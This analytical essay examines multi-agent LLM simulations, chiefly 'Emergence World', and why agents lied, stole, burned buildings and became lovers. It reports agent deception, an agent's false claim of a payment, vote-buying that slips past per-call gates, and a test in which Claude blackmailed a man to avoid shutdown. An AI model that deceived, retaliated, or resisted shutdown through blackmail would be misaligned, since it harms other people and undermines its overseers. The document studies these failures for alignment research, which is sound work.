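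*Agentic Large Language Models* also notes that scripted and emergent behaviour lie on a spectrum, and that even tightly scripted systems do things nobody designed. In the mixed world, Lovely laid 47 bricks to build a five-column monument to agents that had died. The designers had asked Lovely to preserve shared history and given it a tool for laying bricks, but the monument was not their idea. The affair between Mira and Flora may belong at a similar point on the spectrum.

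The critique therefore weakens some claims drawn from Emergence World more than others. One run is enough to show that Gemini 3 Flash, given this prompt, can produce two agents that declare themselves lovers and burn down buildings, but showing that such agents tend to become lovers or arsonists would require the controls.

### Blocking the act instead of rewriting the character

Designers can also limit what a character does without determining its motives. They can use runtime gates, which are conditions the software checks before it carries out a tool call. In Emergence World, agents can vote only at the town hall, can accept an invitation only if one exists, and can use some joint tools only after a partner consents. In the mixed world, the software blocked a one-credit (1 CC) transfer because Genome could not afford it. Two seconds later, Genome lied to another agent, saying "1 CC sent".

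The crimes had much weaker gates. An agent had to be near its victim to punch or rob it, and at a building to burn it. Akkil and colleagues suggest stronger conditions for real deployments, such as signed authorisations that the software verifies before it runs a sensitive call. A gate like that would have stopped Flora from using the arson tool without authorisation, however vengeful her diary became. They did not test this, since every criminal tool remained usable throughout. Written bans failed with some models in the experiment, which is a reason to try gates but doesn't show how well they would work.

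Gates can also miss joint harm. Agents can lie through the ordinary messaging tools, and a gate would have to detect the lies to stop them. A gate that checks one call at a time can also let through a scheme made entirely of permitted steps. In Emergence World, agents are allowed to pay each other and to vote for each other's proposals, so one agent can buy another's vote with credits without either making a call that the software would refuse.

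## Story expectations learned from text

If a designer offers an agent the label "romantic partner" without describing what couples do next, the model can fill that in from its training text, which contains many couples, rivals, outlaws and people who commit arson out of revenge. On this second explanation, the prompt in Emergence World provided an opening situation, and the models continued it the way such stories usually go.

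The argument needs four premises:

1. Training text is full of plots that follow familiar courses. Hardly anyone disputes this.
2. Models learn these courses and keep them through post-training. Experiments with stories in training data support this in part.
3. When an agent's situation resembles the start of a plot, its actions shift toward the usual continuation, even if another action would serve it better. Researchers have tested a version of this with agents working alone.
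4. The same happens between agents, so that a quarrel tends to become a feud and a declared couple tends to act like one. Nobody has tested this directly.

Novels have been part of the training data since early models such as BERT. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) studies what fiction added to BERT by comparing it with a version trained only on Wikipedia. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, propose that models learn roles such as hero, antagonist and underdog from human writing and gradually adopt them as a conversation gets longer. They acknowledge that none of the studies they reviewed isolates this effect in long conversations. One study they cite is evidence against the proposal, since models played characters less faithfully the more villainous the characters were, and replaced subtle malice with plain aggression. Fiction has many subtle villains,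 so post-training must have changed what the models learned from it.

### Three investigations with the same structure

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) provides the best test of whether a story changes an agent's actions. The researchers built three text games that pose the same decisions in different settings: a student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer traces an IT fault, and a detective looks into a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

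Each game has four stages, six locations and seven scenarios. On every turn, the agent picks an action from a menu. It can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move elsewhere. It can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the software clears the agent's context and carries over only its last answer.

Each agent also received one of ten personas, each about 80 words and worded the same in every game. One persona describes someone who skims and trusts first impressions, and another describes someone who prefers to learn through conversation. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) played every combination of game, persona and scenario three times, for 1,890 sessions in total.

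The setting made a large difference to what the agents did. These are GPT-4o's average shares of actions, with movement making up the rest:

| Setting | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| IT fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models also read most in the IT game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the mansion. Wang and colleagues think this reflects stereotypes in training text, where doctors consult, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence. They call such a tendency a narrative prior because the task's story framing triggers it, rather than the structure of the decisions.

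To compare the influence of story and persona, they calculated the share of the variation in each action that each factor accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the total squared variation around the average, and $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the part associated with differences in story or persona. For reading, talking and testing, story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much variation as persona. The difference was smaller for movement, and in Llama's case persona accounted for slightly more variation than story (25% against 21%). Personas still mattered within a game. In Llama's disease game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona.

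Favouring documents in the IT game would be sensible if documents were more useful there, so Wang and colleagues checked whether each game's favoured action correlated with success. In the IT game it did, at about 0.34 for all three models. In the disease game, more talking correlated with less success for GPT-4o (−0.29) but with slightly more for Llama (0.18). In the mansion, more testing correlated with less success for GPT-OSS (−0.25) and Llama (−0.14).

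They conclude that narrative priors hurt performance more often than not, but their figures are more evenly balanced. Across the nine pairs of model and game, the favoured action was significantly associated with success in four, with failure in three, and with neither in two. These are correlations, and an agent may keep talking because it is stuck. The results support the weaker claim that the agents often favoured actions that did not help them.

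Further checks, all on GPT-4o, make it more likely that the setting itself was responsible. The researchers predicted, before running a fourth game about a faulty dish in a professional kitchen, that it would produce more talk than the average of the first three. It did, but only by 21% to 18%. They also replaced the verbs in the menu with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA to test whether the word "talk" explained the preference. With the codes, the share of talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%. This check had only seven sessions per game, but it gave no sign that the preference depended on the verb.

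The effect also persisted under direct orders. When the researchers told agents that at least 60% of their actions should be of one type, the agents usually did more of it, but the size of the increase still depended on the game.

### Concrete words in a persona

Wang and colleagues also wanted to know why some personas remain recognisable from one story to the next. They took sixteen measures of behaviour and expressed each persona's average relative to the other personas in the same game:

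$$\hat{b}_{p,f}^{(g)} = \frac{b_{p,f}^{(g)} - \mu_f^{(g)}}{\sigma_f^{(g)}}$$

Here $b_{p,f}^{(g)}$ is the average of persona $p$ on measure $f$ in game $g$, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that measure in that game. A value of 0.88 for talking, for instance, means that the persona talked 0.88 standard deviations more than was usual there. The behavioural consistency index is the average correlation between a persona's profiles in the three pairs of games:

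$$\text{BCI}_p = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{(g_i, g_j)} \text{corr}\left(\hat{b}_p^{(g_i)}, \hat{b}_p^{(g_j)}\right)$$

An index near 1 means that a persona differs from the average in the same ways in every game, and an index near 0 means that its profile in one game does not help predict its profile in another. Averaged over the models, the persona that prefers conversation scored highest, at 0.44, and the one that looks for the big picture scored lowest, at −0.13.

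The researchers attribute the difference to behavioural anchors. "Conversation" corresponds to an action on the menu, whereas "overall concepts" does not. They counted a measure as an anchor if the persona's score differed from the average by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction, in every game. The number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in the index. Part of this relationship results from the method, because both figures come from the same scores, and a persona that consistently differs from the average on many measures will tend to have similar profiles across games.

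A rewriting experiment avoids this problem. The researchers rewrote the conversational persona without its concrete words, so that a preference for "conversation and discussion" became "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". With GPT-4o, the index fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

The percentage overstates the result. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the shuffles scored above 0.33, so the original 0.22 was already within the range of chance. Most of the fall came from one pair of games, the IT fault and the diamond theft. The rewrite also replaced plain English with jargon, which may have weakened the persona for a different reason. In a second test, removing the concrete words lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.37 for a persona that examines every resource once. This drop is larger in absolute terms, but the persona had scored about zero with GPT-4o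 in the main experiment, so the 0.86 is hard to interpret.

Concrete words also don't seem to be necessary. The persona that skims and moves on had the second-highest index, even though it contained none of the action words on the researchers' list. Their advice to describe a character through actions rather than abstract traits is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that settings matter.

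Concrete wording did not guarantee the described behavior in Emergence World either. Anchor's job called for physical confrontation and the town had a tool for punching, but Anchor rarely fought in the mixed world.

### From a lone detective to a town

Each of these games had only one agent, and the people it questioned were part of the game, so no other agent could become its partner or enemy. Even in the mansion, the agent could only investigate a theft. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to investigation stories, so applying them to love affairs and feuds is an inference. A preference for reading over talking is also far less serious than arson.

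Shared story expectations may not have been the main influence on behavior in Emergence World. In the investigation games, three different models had nearly the same expectations. The five towns also shared a setting, but their crime counts differed widely. Expectations common to all the models could not have produced that difference, although they might influence what kind of trouble a model causes when it does cause trouble.

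Experiments with several agents have used much simpler situations. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, had four copies of Llama 3.1 70B play a game about shared money. In each of five rounds, every agent received ten tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so an agent that contributed $t$ tokens ended the round with

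$$\pi = 10 - t + \frac{1.5 \sum_i t_i}{4}$$

Each agent's prompt also said that its behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story its mother used to read. Groups that shared a story about teamwork generally contributed more than groups that shared a nonsensical story or an instruction to maximise their own reward. When the researchers gave each agent a random story or instruction, the agents told to maximise their reward earned the most, and some agents with teamwork stories did poorly.

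The game's payoff rule largely explains this reversal. An agent gets back only 0.375 of each token it contributes, so in a mixed group the agent that gives less always earns more, whatever its reason for giving less. The prompt also explicitly told the agents that the story affected them. The experiment therefore shows that agents follow an instruction given as a story, not that they act out a plot because their situation resembles one.

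A subtler change of wording had a large effect at first. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents playing a similar game contributed 75% of their money in the first round when researchers called it the "Teamwork Game" and 30% when they called it the "Taxation Game". By the fifth round, the agents contributed 55% and 45%. An effect that fades this quickly is unlikely to sustain a two-week feud on its own, but the software in Emergence World repeats the setting and each agent's relationships at the start of every turn, which might keep renewing the effect.

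The method used in the investigation games would also work for a town. Researchers could keep every rule and tool but change the story. The residents could staff a research station, and the arson tool could become a request to close a building for four hours. If agents with a grievance closed buildings about as often as they had burned them, the tool's effect would matter more to them than the drama of a fire. If the closures largely stopped, the story would be the more likely cause of the arson.

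### What models learn from stories about AI

The prompts in Emergence World described the residents as AI agents, so stories about AI may influence their behavior as much as stories about lovers and outlaws. Many fictional machines lie, seize power or refuse to shut down, and commentary on AI risk describes many more.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects a model's conduct. The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then answered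 thousands of short dilemmas with one acceptable and one harmful option. The table shows the share of harmful choices before post-training.

| Training text | Dilemmas that the synthetic documents covered | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

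Some of the difference survived post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. But the model trained with extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so adding stories about bad AI does not always make a model worse. The models were also small, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in a town.

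OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an attempt to scale this up. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some of the same documents, then trained it to reason but gave it no safety training. The good and bad examples still had the expected effects on the original dilemmas, but the effects were smaller. Neither set of documents made a significant difference on average in tests where the model worked as an agent. Those tests most resemble life in a simulated town, so the result is evidence against AI stories having a strong effect there.

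In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion. They looked at a test in which a model could use an affair to blackmail a man who was about to shut it down. They think Claude 4 treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Its safety training was mostly chat and had not covered agents with tools. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it had moved further from its trained character.

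The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the character it wants, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. This is good evidence that fiction in training can change what an agent does, but weaker evidence that the model treated the test as a story. A small set of chats in which the assistant advised people on ethical dilemmas, with no fiction, reduced misconduct to about 1% across three such tests. In the reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model that chose blackmail cited its assigned goal and the threat of being shut down, not a plot. Story expectations could have influenced the model without appearing in its reasoning, but its stated goal is a sufficient motive.

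AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining is a minor influence compared with post-training, citing Claude 4, which mostly acts like a helpful assistant and not like the Terminator. Claude 4 models also resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test. Both observations make sense if post-training determines behavior in the situations it covered and expectations learned in pretraining shape behavior elsewhere. For many models, post-training probably didn't cover a town with an arson tool and advice to flirt.

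Most love stories and feuds are about people, but *Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that an AI can apply such stories to itself. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human advisers. In 100 of them, an adviser started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. It still identified as an AI while it copied the human characters.

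Characters that resembled the model had the most influence on it. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The model Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the preference reversed. An assigned persona may therefore bring habits that its designer never mentioned, because the model learned them from similar characters. Blackbox's job description could have worked this way.

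However, the fine-tuning data consisted only of these stories, and the effect was much weaker in a base model when the researchers mixed in text more like ordinary pretraining data. Evidence from ordinary training is scarce, but *Story Imprinting* cites one suggestive case. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

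### The Waluigi conjecture

An earlier version of the story explanation predicted that good characters would turn bad. Nardo (2023) proposed in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)* that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to bring out the opposite trait. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives three reasons why prompting a model to play a character can make the opposite character easier to elicit. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Once a prompt has specified a character in detail, describing its opposite takes little extra information. And stories usually set an antagonist against the protagonist. The post also conjectures that the bad character is an attractor, a state that conversations end up in and don't leave, because a polite reply could come from a rude character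 who is pretending, but a single rude reply rules out a character who is always polite.

The last step overlooks what polite replies reveal. Suppose that Luigi is always polite, that Waluigi is polite half the time, and that each is equally likely at the start. After $n$ polite replies in a row, the probability that the character is Luigi is

$$P(\text{Luigi}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-n}}$$

After ten polite replies, the chance that the character is Luigi is 99.9%. The chance of ever getting a rude reply is only 50%, the same as the initial chance that the character is Waluigi, so a long conversation does not have to turn bad. The argument that it will is somewhat stronger if the model can no longer see the early replies, as happens when an agent's software drops old memories.

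Nardo's main evidence was a collection of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, turned hostile and stayed hostile. People tend to share the conversations that go wrong, so the collection is weak evidence of how often this happens. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) later formalised a mechanism that could produce the effect, but this does not show that the mechanism exists in a working model. A reply to Nardo, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, expressed doubt that the effect would occur for simple traits that are already common in the training data.

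Most later experiments count against Nardo's conjecture. The documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added often described the harmful option and the AI's reasons for rejecting it. By Nardo's reasoning, these documents should have made the harmful character easier to bring out, but harmful answers became much rarer. This does not refute the conjecture, because a model can behave better by default and still be easy to provoke. But published stories also became calmer when language models took over their characters, and the all-Claude town in Emergence World had no recorded crime.

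## How agents change one another's conduct

The prompt and the training text affect each agent separately, but agents in a town also read one another's messages. When Flora compliments Mira, the compliment goes into Mira's prompt and Mira's answer goes into Flora's, so each can build on what the other wrote. According to the third explanation, this exchange can turn a slight tendency toward affection or violence into a romance or a feud that neither agent would have reached alone.

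### A loop with a gain

A toy calculation shows when a small lean grows. Suppose two agents take turns writing, and $w_t$ is the warmth of message number $t$. Each agent repeats the warmth of the last message multiplied by a number $g$, called the gain:

$$w_{t+1} = g\,w_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_t = g^t\,w_0$$

With a gain of 1.1, each reply is 10% warmer than the one before, and after thirty replies the conversation is about 17 times as warm as it was at the start. With a gain of 0.9, about 4% of the original warmth is left after thirty replies. With a gain of exactly 1, the warmth stays the same.

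Most agents presumably also have some warmth of their own, which they would show even to a cold partner. Adding a constant $b$ for this gives

$$w_{t+1} = b + g\,w_t$$

If $g$ is between 0 and 1, the warmth now settles at $b/(1-g)$ however warm or cold the first message was, which makes that level a simple example of an attractor. With $b = 1$, the level is 2 for a gain of 0.5 and 10 for a gain of 0.9, so a loop can greatly amplify an agent's own tendency and still level off. If $g$ is 1 or more, the warmth keeps rising until something outside the formula stops it, such as the end of the conversation.

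When two agents have different gains, the outcome depends on the product of their gains. An agent with a gain of 1.3 will escalate with a copy of itself but calm down with a partner whose gain is 0.7, because $1.3 \times 0.7 = 0.91$, which is less than 1. The same arithmetic applies when agents trade blows. In the Grok world, Anchor demanded that Flora return double what she had stolen, which is a gain of 2.

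### Two copies of Claude

The best-known attractor appeared in tests of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic connected two instances of the model with almost no instructions beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then consistently thanked each other profusely and turned to spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence.

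The talk in 200 such conversations almost always took the same general direction. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Emoji use varied more. Most conversations contained no spiral emoji, but a single one contained 2,725, about 91% of all the spirals in the set, so runaway repetition of one symbol was an exception.

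Jake Eaton, who interviewed Anthropic's Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the bliss state as the result of "some sort of feedback loop". The order of events fits this, but a single model that writes at length about consciousness might also become mystical on its own. To tell the difference, someone would have to pair one instance with a partner that gives only plain, fixed replies and see whether the instance still reaches that state.

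Some of Anthropic's other observations suggest that the state needs time and, usually, a lack of anything else to do. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the thanks but before the spiritual stage. In about 13% of automated safety tests, however, Opus 4 reached the same state within 50 turns even though it had a task or role. In one test, it began by planning a criminal network and finished with Buddhist phrases.

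Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 1,160 simulated scenarios, many about extreme matters such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Spiritual declarations were rare. The model's partner in these scenarios was an auditor built on the closely related Opus 4, so the difference from the free conversations is more likely due to the subject than to the partner.

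In 2026, Anthropic repeated the free conversations with several generations of Claude for its report on Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, starting from variants of one instruction to act freely.

| Model | Most common topic | Notable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
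| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic of 72% of conversations for Claude Sonnet 4 but fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The spiritual ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, then rose to 37 for Mythos Preview.

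The set-up was the same for every model, so training must have changed where the conversations went. The tendency to drift into some kind of loop was more persistent than any topic. Some pairs began by inventing a small task, but it faded within a few turns, and they then either tried to end the exchange or repeated themselves. Mutual influence may explain why copies fall into loops, though the content of those loops depends on the model.

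None of the recurring endings was a love affair or a quarrel. The Opus 4 instances were always warm and thanked each other at length, but without names, jobs or a list of relationship types, they did not become couples. An agent in a town also has more reasons to leave a conversation, because it has to earn credits and recharge. But its software keeps the relationship in the prompt, so Monday's conversation can influence Tuesday's.

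### When the partner is a different model

Two copies of the same model have the same tendencies, so their conversations can't show which agent influences the other more. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, therefore compared conversations between copies with conversations between different models. They used seven models and twenty controversial topics. In each 20-turn debate, one agent was told to support a statement and the other to oppose it.

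Every message was converted into an embedding of 384 numbers, and the average embedding for its topic was subtracted so that debates about different policies could be compared. Debates between copies of the same model began in roughly the same region whichever model was used, then separated. Each model's endpoints, the positions of its agents' last messages, tended to fall in a region of their own.

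To measure how distinct these regions are, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score:

$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Here $W(A)$ is the average squared distance between model $A$'s endpoints and their centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an endpoint of $A$ and an endpoint of $B$. A score above 1 is interpreted as a sign that even the nearest other model is farther away than $A$'s own spread. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

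This threshold is too easy to pass, however. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two centres, the average distance can be written as

$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2$$

The right-hand side is never smaller than $W(A)$, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with exactly the same range of endpoints would score 2, so a score above 1 doesn't prove that two regions are separate. Four of the eight published scores are below 2, but a low score doesn't prove that the regions overlap, since the nearest model may have a tighter spread.

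Other checks are better evidence that the endpoints depend on the model. When the researchers repeated some debates three times, the models returned to similar regions. The separation also appeared when both agents were neutral discussants, so the instruction to argue did not cause it.

With these endpoints as a reference, the researchers could measure how far a partner pulls an agent away from its usual finish. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the endpoints of two models when each talks to a copy of itself, and $m_A$ the endpoint of $A$ when it talks to $B$. The pull on $A$ is

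$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\|s_B - s_A\|^2}$$

A value of 0 means that $A$ did not move toward $B$'s usual endpoint, and 1 means that $A$ reached it. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.54 for Gemini Flash and 0.27 for Claude Haiku. Haiku also moved each of its partners more than they moved it, although the difference was very small with Qwen 3.5.

Chance inflates these figures somewhat. An endpoint varies a little from run to run, so if $s_A$ happens to be unusual, an ordinary repeat will on average count as movement toward $B$. Contraction is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the distance between the two endpoints in a mixed debate with the distance between $s_A$ and $s_B$. By this measure, partners usually become more alike, but how much depends heavily on the pair. The gap shrank by 23.6% on average and by 68% for the pair of GPT-4o mini and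 GPT-4.1 nano, but it grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

They also moved in directions unrelated to the partner's usual endpoint, by about 0.8 of the distance between $s_A$ and $s_B$. A mixed conversation is therefore more than an average of the two models' conversations with their own copies, and how each model behaves with its copies won't fully predict how the two behave together.

A separate language model scored the messages for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners began to do the same. Haiku's behavior matches Anthropic's finding about its free conversations. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite drew more flattery from their partners. This flattery is the study's closest result to the warmth in the toy calculation, and it shows that a warm manner can pass from one model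 to another.

Opinions, however, settled at a level specific to each model when two copies discussed a topic without assigned sides, instead of becoming steadily more extreme. This matches the version of the formula with a constant and a gain below 1. Ko and Geiping mention the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that Claude's spiritual state arises because each instance returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, which would be a gain above 1. In mixed debates, some agents softened, some GPT agents changed sides, and Grok kept its position throughout.

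If mutual influence produced the romance between Mira and Flora, their affectionate messages and gestures should have become more frequent before either agent chose the label "romantic partner". If the increase came only afterwards, the label in the prompt would be the more likely cause. The full record of tool calls in Emergence World could show which came first.

### Echoing

Agents can also influence each other so much that one adopts the other's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2025) named this failure for the way one agent begins to mirror its partner's language and aims. According to *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), that study found echoing across many models and subjects, and more often in longer conversations.

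Luo and Laban studied conversations between a client, who has an assigned persona and a problem, and a responder who listens. In one example, a client anxious about money asks for help, and the responder suggests starting with the basics. In only its second message, the client asks, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", as though the responder were the one in trouble. Later the client offers emotional support, and the responder thanks it.

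They propose three causes:

- **Labels.** Chat models learn to treat text marked "user" as a request from someone else and text marked "assistant" as their own. If two agents read one transcript with the same marks, the marks will be wrong for one of them.
- **Training.** Post-training rewards helpfulness and gives a model little practice in being the person who needs help. A model in the client's part may therefore slip back into giving advice.
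- **Feedback.** Once one agent slips, the slip becomes part of what the other reads. The other agent may copy it, which makes the next slip more likely.

Their remedy stores who wrote each message and relabels the history for each agent, so that its own lines appear under "self" and the other agent's under "partner". They tested it on 50 personas with three conversations each, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with an ordinary history, depending on the combination, and in none with the relabelled history.

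A language model that judged the same conversations, however, still flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of those with the relabelled history. The rate it flagged fell in eight of the nine combinations, in most cases by more than half, but rose from 4% to 7% in the other. Relabelling the history clearly helps, but it eliminates echoing only if the annotators were right about every conversation the judge flagged.

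Changing only the labels had a large effect, which favours the first cause. But Luo and Laban argue that clearer labels would also weaken the feedback, and they did not test the causes separately. In their example, the client slipped after a single suggestion from the responder, too early for feedback to have built up gradually. A better test of feedback would pair the client with a scripted responder that never leaves its role. If the client still slipped as often, feedback would not be needed to explain the slips.

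How often the client echoed depended heavily on its model. GPT-4o-mini echoed in at least 57% of conversations with every partner, and Qwen-Plus in no more than 33%. But the partner could also make a character harder to recognise. In the larger dataset, the researchers matched each conversation with the one whose client spoke most similarly. When GPT-4o-mini played both parts, the two clients had the same persona 96% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini played the client and DeepSeek the responder, this fell to 50%.

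Agents probably confuse labels less often in Emergence World. The prompt gives an agent its name at the start of each turn, and recent conversations appear as tool calls with their results, so the model has clear signs of which words were its own. If Mira came to behave like Flora, she was more likely responding to what Flora did than mistaking Flora's role for her own.

### Violations in mixed company

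In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents broke the rules in the mixed world and in the world where that model ran every agent. They call a change in an agent's rule-keeping "normative drift" when they attribute it to the conduct of the agents around it.

| Model | Agents in the mixed world | Violations there | Share of actions, mixed world | Share of actions, single-model world |
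|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | 3 | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | 2 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Only the change for Grok is large. The Grok agents took 2,277 actions in the mixed world and committed ten violations, compared with about 105 at their usual rate. The changes for GPT-5-mini and Claude amount to a few events, and the Gemini figure depends mostly on Flora and Mira.

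Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's better conduct to a "low-violation majority" around its agents, but elsewhere they write that the two Claude agents in the same world lived among a "high-violation majority". The first description is right by number of agents, since eight of the ten residents committed nine violations or fewer. An agent's experience of the town would still have depended on how often it met the two who committed more.

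The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the other models from the effect of the characters Grok played. Grok ran all ten characters in its own world, including Anchor, whose job involves physical confrontation, but only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in the mixed world. A fair comparison would cover only those three characters in both worlds. It would probably still show a fall in violations, because Blackbox threw the first recorded punch in the Grok world but committed only nine violations in the mixed one.

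Two processes could have produced that fall. The Grok agents may have learned from their neighbours that people in this town don't hit each other. Or they may have been as ready to hit back as before, but had fewer blows to answer. In the toy calculation, the second possibility corresponds to a high-gain agent with low-gain partners, and the fighting can die out without any change in that agent.

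The early days offer some evidence for the second possibility. The automatic classifier flagged 47 actions in the mixed world during its first four days, compared with 315 in the Grok world. The classifier's raw counts are inflated, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the Grok agents in the mixed world had much calmer neighbours at first.

There was plenty of provocation later. Flora and Mira committed 143 acts of violence over the whole run. If they had chosen their victims evenly, about 48 of these would have been against Grok agents. The Grok agents committed only nine acts of violence in total, which would then look more like restraint. But the published counts don't identify the victims, and at least two of the three Grok agents died before the end, perhaps before the worst of the violence. Someone could settle the matter by using the logs to count how often Grok agents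 in each world hit back after being hit.

Lying is another test of whether agents adopt the habits of those around them. Akkil and colleagues used the mixed world's records to confirm twelve deceptions, and attributed ten to Gemini agents and none to Claude agents. The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, evidently did not pick up their neighbours' habit of lying. This is only weak evidence of resistance, because confirmed lies were uncommon everywhere. In the all-Claude world, ten agents produced about six deceptive episodes, including organised experiments in deception, so two agents might easily have produced none by chance.

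### Kade's revenge

The whole rise in violations among Claude agents comes from one quarrel. Kade committed no violations in the all-Claude world or in the first nine days of the mixed one, although Flora had been burning buildings there since the fourth day. By the tenth day, she had burned Kade's home and the public library twice each. Kade then threatened her, listing the fires and ending with "And I'm still here", and stole from her twice. The threat and the two thefts were the only violations among Kade's 4,122 actions in that world.

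Akkil and colleagues describe the acts as retaliatory, but under the heading "Cross-Contamination" they also present them as normative drift in an individual agent. These descriptions lead to different predictions. A retaliating agent should target whoever harmed it and then stop, while an agent that has adopted a lawless norm should break rules against people who have done it no harm and continue after the quarrel is over.

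Kade's conduct fits retaliation much better than it fits a spread of the town's norms. All three acts were against Flora, they followed a specific injury, and Kade did not repeat them when Flora burned twelve more buildings two days later. The injury was serious because agents can recharge only at home. Lovely, who ran on the same model and lived in the same town, committed no violations. If the town's norms had spread to Claude agents in general, Lovely should have shown some sign of it.

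A weaker version of the norm reading is harder to dismiss. Kade could have filed a complaint at the police station or proposed a punishment at the town hall, and either would have been better than a threat and two thefts. Perhaps Kade had learned from ten days in a divided town that complaints achieve little, or that stealing was a normal way to settle a dispute. Kade's diary and any earlier complaints would be the best evidence. The thefts would look like a last resort if Kade had first tried legal remedies without success, while the norm reading would gain support if Kade had begun to describe theft as ordinary.

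The absence of violations in the all-Claude world doesn't help decide between the readings. Nobody there burned anything, so no Claude agent had a fire to retaliate for. A fixed disposition to retaliate after a second attack on one's home would produce no violations in that world and three in the other.

This matters for how developers test agents. Akkil and colleagues conclude that a model certified as safe in isolation may behave unsafely among other vendors' models, so certification should use representative mixtures of models. If Kade was retaliating, a developer could detect that disposition more easily by testing a single agent with a scripted neighbour that burns its home twice. If agents absorb norms, only a populated world would reveal the problem.

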